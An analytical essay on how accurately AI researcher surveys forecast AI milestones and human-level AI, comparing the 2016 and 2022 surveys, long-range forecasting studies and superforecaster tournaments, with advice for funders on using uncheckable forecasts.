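Whether a milestone about proving theorems was met depends on how strictly a judge applies its wording. AI systems clearly prove results that belong in top journals. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and many mathematicians consider the disproof worthy of a top journal. Liu reports that in November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

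AI also seems to do such work routinely, and increasingly without help. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results. A model found the arguments, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October OpenAI released 372 more, almost all of them produced by a single AI agent from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

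It is unclear whether AI has met the requirement of "generating the theorems to prove". These systems have mostly worked on problems that people had already posed, and Liu treats proposing conjectures as a separate stage of research from proving them. The milestone may still be unmet if generating a theorem means choosing a worthwhile question, but AI has met it if generating one only means arriving at a new result. The forecast date for a 50% chance of meeting the milestone is still 40 years away.

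The 5 km race is another milestone that can be feasible without having been achieved. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is 57:20. The robot found its own way round the course, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Its average pace was just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, faster than any human has run that distance. Someone who wants the exact event would still need to see a robot race the best human runners over 5 km, but it is hard to doubt that a robot could win.

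By 2023, Levermore and Alexander had both accepted that newer chatbots were good enough to meet the essay milestone. Levermore thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was too, though he hadn't looked at it in depth. Many schools now also check for AI writing, but the survey mentioned only plagiarism. Translation was already close to meeting its milestone in 2023, when one commenter found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they did, except with idioms. Models have improved greatly since, but the milestone covers "most popular languages", not just one pair.

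The other five milestones were unmet on Levermore's 2023 list, which is too old to show what is feasible now. Judging the reading-aloud milestone requires a blind test with expert listeners. A top-forty hit made by AI would settle the song milestone, but the lack of one wouldn't, because a song also needs promotion to reach the charts. A robot that folds laundry neatly but slowly would fail the laundry milestone. The Angry Birds and StarCraft milestones still depend on what a leading lab could do with a year's work, even if no lab has tried.

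An overall score would need verdicts on all 32 milestones. Scoring only the settled ones would be misleading, because clear successes are easier to settle than tasks that AI may or may not be able to do.

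## What a short-run score says about long-run forecasts

Levermore's scores bear only indirectly on forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers forecast the milestones fairly well over 5.5 years. If people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over several decades, the researchers' dates for HLMI deserve more weight than a sceptic would otherwise give them.

The scores support only the opening claim, and the support is modest because 0.21 is barely better than the score from giving every milestone the same probability. Levermore wrote that he had "not found any evidence either way" on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones. He asked readers to update only slightly.

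An example with invented numbers shows why the update has to be slight. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the researchers have short-run skill and, if they do, a 30% chance that it extends to 40 years. If long-run skill requires short-run skill, the chance that they have long-run skill is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. A good score might raise the 50% to 80%, and so the 15% to 24%, but even a perfect score couldn't raise it above 30%.

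HLMI also differs from the milestones because it requires machines to do every task, while each milestone is a single task. The date of HLMI therefore depends on whichever task takes longest, so researchers could be right about most tasks and still be wrong about HLMI's date by decades.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and the same definition of an expert. The response rate was 17%, and about 6% of respondents had also answered in 2016. If AI researchers have a stable skill at this kind of forecasting, the new group should have done about as well as the old one.

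Alexander found that it did much worse. By his count, AI had met nine milestones by 2023, all of them before the new group's 50% dates. In eight cases the group had given AI less than a 10% chance of meeting the milestone so soon.

Nine milestones were met early and none late, but none could have been late yet because the group's earliest 50% date was 2024. The count of nine may also be too low, because Alexander's table for the 2022 survey leaves out noisy speech transcription and video from a new angle, both of which he had counted as met when he graded the 2016 forecasts.

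The eight big misses are better evidence. Some of them were on milestones AI had already reached. AI had won at poker in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. By 2021, AI had also sorted images of unfamiliar objects into groups and written simple Python, but respondents expected both in 2025. Alexander wondered whether people had assumed they were misreading a question about something that had already happened, so he looked at five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

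AI had already met three of the nine milestones, and it met at least five of the other six before their 10% dates. Roughly 30 milestones were still open, so a well-calibrated group should have had about three such surprises at most. But ChatGPT accounts for most of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

The group was also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. Respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds soonest.

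In a comment on Levermore's post, Alexander wrote that the new survey "seems like total garbage" and that the 2016 group had perhaps just been lucky. He rejected the explanation that AI had become less predictable after mid-2022, because some of the 2016 group's apparent successes were also due to ChatGPT.

Levermore partly agreed. After a quick look at the data, he thought many of the forecasts were bad and that respondents seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments". But he thought some medians were not terrible, such as those for the top-forty song, which had fallen from ten years to about five, and for answering open-ended questions, which had fallen from ten to about three. Alexander's table gives seven and five years instead, so the respondents may have been less up to date than Levermore thought.

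### A distance that sounds reasonable

Alexander argues that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year they are asked. He starts from Platt's Law, the observation that people tend to predict transformative AI will arrive in about 30 years, whenever they make the forecast. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in 2016 and "six years" again in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 answer looks prescient and the 2022 answer foolish, though both came from the same habit.

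Respondents' dates would have slipped by six years between the surveys if they always predicted the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The median slip was three years, so Alexander concluded that respondents were about halfway between the two.

His table suggests that round numbers strongly affected the size of the slips. In 2022, 22 of the 32 median dates were exactly five or ten years away. The eight milestones that slipped by only one year had all gone from ten years away to five. Another five slipped by the full six years because they had stayed at five or ten years away. Three years is therefore the middle of a mix of small and large slips, and few milestones slipped by that amount.

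In 2016, four milestones had 50% dates more than ten years away. The 2022 group moved all four earlier, by between four and 29 years, and moved all but one of the other 28 later. It moved the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027, and AI systems solved all of the December 2025 problems. The 2022 group was far more accurate than the 2016 group on this milestone, so "total garbage" is too harsh.

Between the surveys, researchers moved their dates later for almost every milestone they had thought was near, and earlier for every one they had thought was far. This weakens the case for using near forecasts to judge distant ones. For example, moving the 2016 forecast for the Putnam later, in line with the near milestones, would have made it less accurate.

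The dates for HLMI don't stay a constant distance away either. When AI Impacts combined all the answers, the 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. If researchers had always said "45 years", the last two dates would have been 2067 and 2068. They may have had good reason to change their minds after ChatGPT, but an estimate that falls by 13 years from one survey to the next was not firm. A planner who still uses the 2016 date is relying on a view that researchers as a group have since dropped.

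### Does accuracy fade with distance?

Levermore suggested testing the link between short-run and long-run skill with data from the forecasting websites PredictionBook and Metaculus. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav had already studied how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead, using about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus that ranged from one day to ten years ahead.

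Across all the forecasts, accuracy was almost unrelated to how far ahead they were made. The correlation between that length of time and the Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Forecasts were even slightly more accurate on questions that took longer to settle. Charles Dillon, whom Levermore quotes, had found the same surprising pattern in 2021, and niplav doubted that it could be explained by experienced forecasters choosing longer questions.

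A likely explanation is that the long-run questions were easier. People may ask whether a government will fall next month, but for ten-year forecasts they may prefer to ask about things that rarely change. Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem. When niplav did this, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites.

These results concern how accuracy fades, and don't show whether the people who forecast best one year ahead also forecast best ten years ahead. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, but the estimates ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years depending on the method, too wide a range to help in judging HLMI forecasts.

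Older forecasts could in principle fill the gap, because enough time has passed to check them. Levermore links to a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in which Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence. Muehlhauser found that even when forecasters were precise, they rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most forecasting exercises also had no simple baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line trend.

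The 2016 survey avoids the first of these problems because respondents gave probabilities. It still has the second, which is why Levermore had to invent his rival groups.

Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting came closest to what he wanted, but most of their long-range forecasts had not yet reached their end dates. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) has since scored some of them. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

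This is the nearest thing to evidence for the missing step in Levermore's argument. Forecasters who were more accurate at five years also lost accuracy more slowly up to 25 years. However, Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, whereas AI has been changing much faster than national borders. And the AI researchers' short-run advantage was small, so even if the pattern holds for AI, it is unclear whether their accuracy would decay slowly or quickly.

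Statistical forecasts can stay fairly accurate over long periods when there is plenty of past data. Rethink Priorities, Levermore's employer at the time of his post, published a test based on eight randomised trials of development programmes such as cash grants and deworming. The test fitted a statistical model to other people's records to estimate how early results relate to later ones. It then used the model and each trial's early results to predict effects one to 20 years ahead, and compared these predictions with the effects the trials later measured.

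For predictions of the same outcome, the squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year, measured in squared standard deviations. The 95% interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth at all. To turn this into advice, the analysis weighs each forecast against a starting assumption that the programme has no effect. If the error keeps growing at the same rate, the weight to give a forecast $t$ years ahead is

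$$w(t) = \frac{0.054}{0.054 + 0.0009\,t}$$

where 0.054 is the variance of the trials' true long-run effects. At 40 years, the distance of the HLMI median in 2016, the formula gives a weight of 60%. Without the adjustment for differences between outcomes, the error grows by 0.0026 a year and the weight at 40 years is 34%. Rethink Priorities calculates that the weight falls to 10% after 561 years, but other assumptions about the error give anything from 68 to 13,276 years. Twenty years of data can't settle which is right.

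Applying that 60% to HLMI would be a mistake. The predictions were too low on average, and the analysis used the trials' actual results to correct this before measuring how the error grew. Nobody can correct the HLMI forecasts this way, because HLMI has no earlier cases.

Economic forecasts show how long a good track record can last. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six simple models on 136 series covering roughly 150 years, including growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. At each point in the past, a model used only the data available by then to produce a range meant to contain the series' average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68% of the time.

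For variables like economic growth, one of the better models was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. Half of its success rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25. At 50 years, none of the six models was well calibrated for any type of variable. In 2016, the median forecast for HLMI was 40 years away, which is further out than these models forecast well. The models also had far more relevant history to draw on than AI researchers do.

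### Other groups' forecasts of AI

Some other groups that forecast AI have much better general track records than AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants spent four months debating long-term risks and updating their forecasts, and finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

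Forecasters in the XPT predicted when a single AI system could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The nine AI specialists who answered also had a median of 2046. Superforecasters gave a 90% range of 2035 to 2120.

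The superforecasters' answers remained inconsistent after more deliberation. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. Hadshar found little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to long-range questions, since they earned their reputations mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

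Metaculus's record also suggests that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple rule, based on how often similar things had happened before, by 1.25 points overall and 0.88 points on AI. Alexander describes the AI lead as only about half the overall lead, but it is closer to 70%. The AI questions may have been harder than the others.

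The 2022 tournament also asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached gold-level scores in July 2025, so both forecasts were clearly too late.

The experts were five years closer than people with better general records, but one question is weak evidence that knowing the subject helps. The miss and the 2022 survey also weaken the idea that one score can reveal a lasting bias. Levermore found the 2016 group neither clearly too fast nor too slow over 5.5 years, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that Alexander counted as met.

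### Using forecasts that nobody can check yet

Muehlhauser was writing for Open Philanthropy, a funder that has to make decisions before long-range forecasts can be checked. It planned to keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn from its own record. Levermore's post gives funders no advice, so the suggestions below are inferences from the evidence.

A planner should write down a probability, a date and what would count as the event. A forecast like "Human-level AI is likely in the medium term" can never be shown wrong because it lacks these details. Muehlhauser found that his own organisation's forecasts were often too vague to judge, because staff wrote them quickly while assessing grants and because what mattered most was hard to define. One remedy he describes is to name judges in advance and forecast their verdict. This would have helped with Levermore's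 milestones, where people argued after the fact about what counted as a good essay or the best StarCraft players. But it costs more, and the forecaster has to predict how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

Nearer checkpoints can help, but only if people with different long-run views expect different results. Suppose someone who expects HLMI in 15 years gives a checkpoint an 80% chance of being reached by 2029, and someone who expects HLMI in 50 years gives it 20%. If it is reached by then, the odds in favour of the shorter timeline quadruple. If both give it 50%, the result doesn't change those odds. Angry Birds would be a poor checkpoint because the result depends so much on whether any lab tries.

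Levermore wanted several groups to answer the same questions, including political pundits, technical experts and professional forecasters. That would replace his invented comparison groups with real ones. A funder could do this cheaply by asking its staff and a few outside specialists the same questions on the same day, and adding a simple baseline such as a continued trend. If the groups disagree about the checkpoints, the funder will find out within a few years whose judgement has been better, though not whose will be better in 2050.

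If a decision can't wait, a useful test is whether a different HLMI date would change it. Levermore's factor of 1.5 is a convenient way to choose dates to compare. Dividing and multiplying the 2016 median of 40 years by 1.5 gives HLMI dates of about 2043 and 2076. A five-year fellowship for training researchers might be worth funding in either case. A plan to invest money for 25 years and spend it just before HLMI would be too late if the earlier date is right.

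A factor of 1.5 is too narrow a range to be the only test, though. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2031, well before 2043. The Putnam milestone had a 50% date 35 years away but was met after nine and a half, an error of nearly a factor of four. Some near-term milestones have come later than forecast, so a plan should also hold up if HLMI is long delayed. The researchers' score on the milestones is much too weak a reason to make a grant that is only worth making if HLMI comes between 2043 and 2076.
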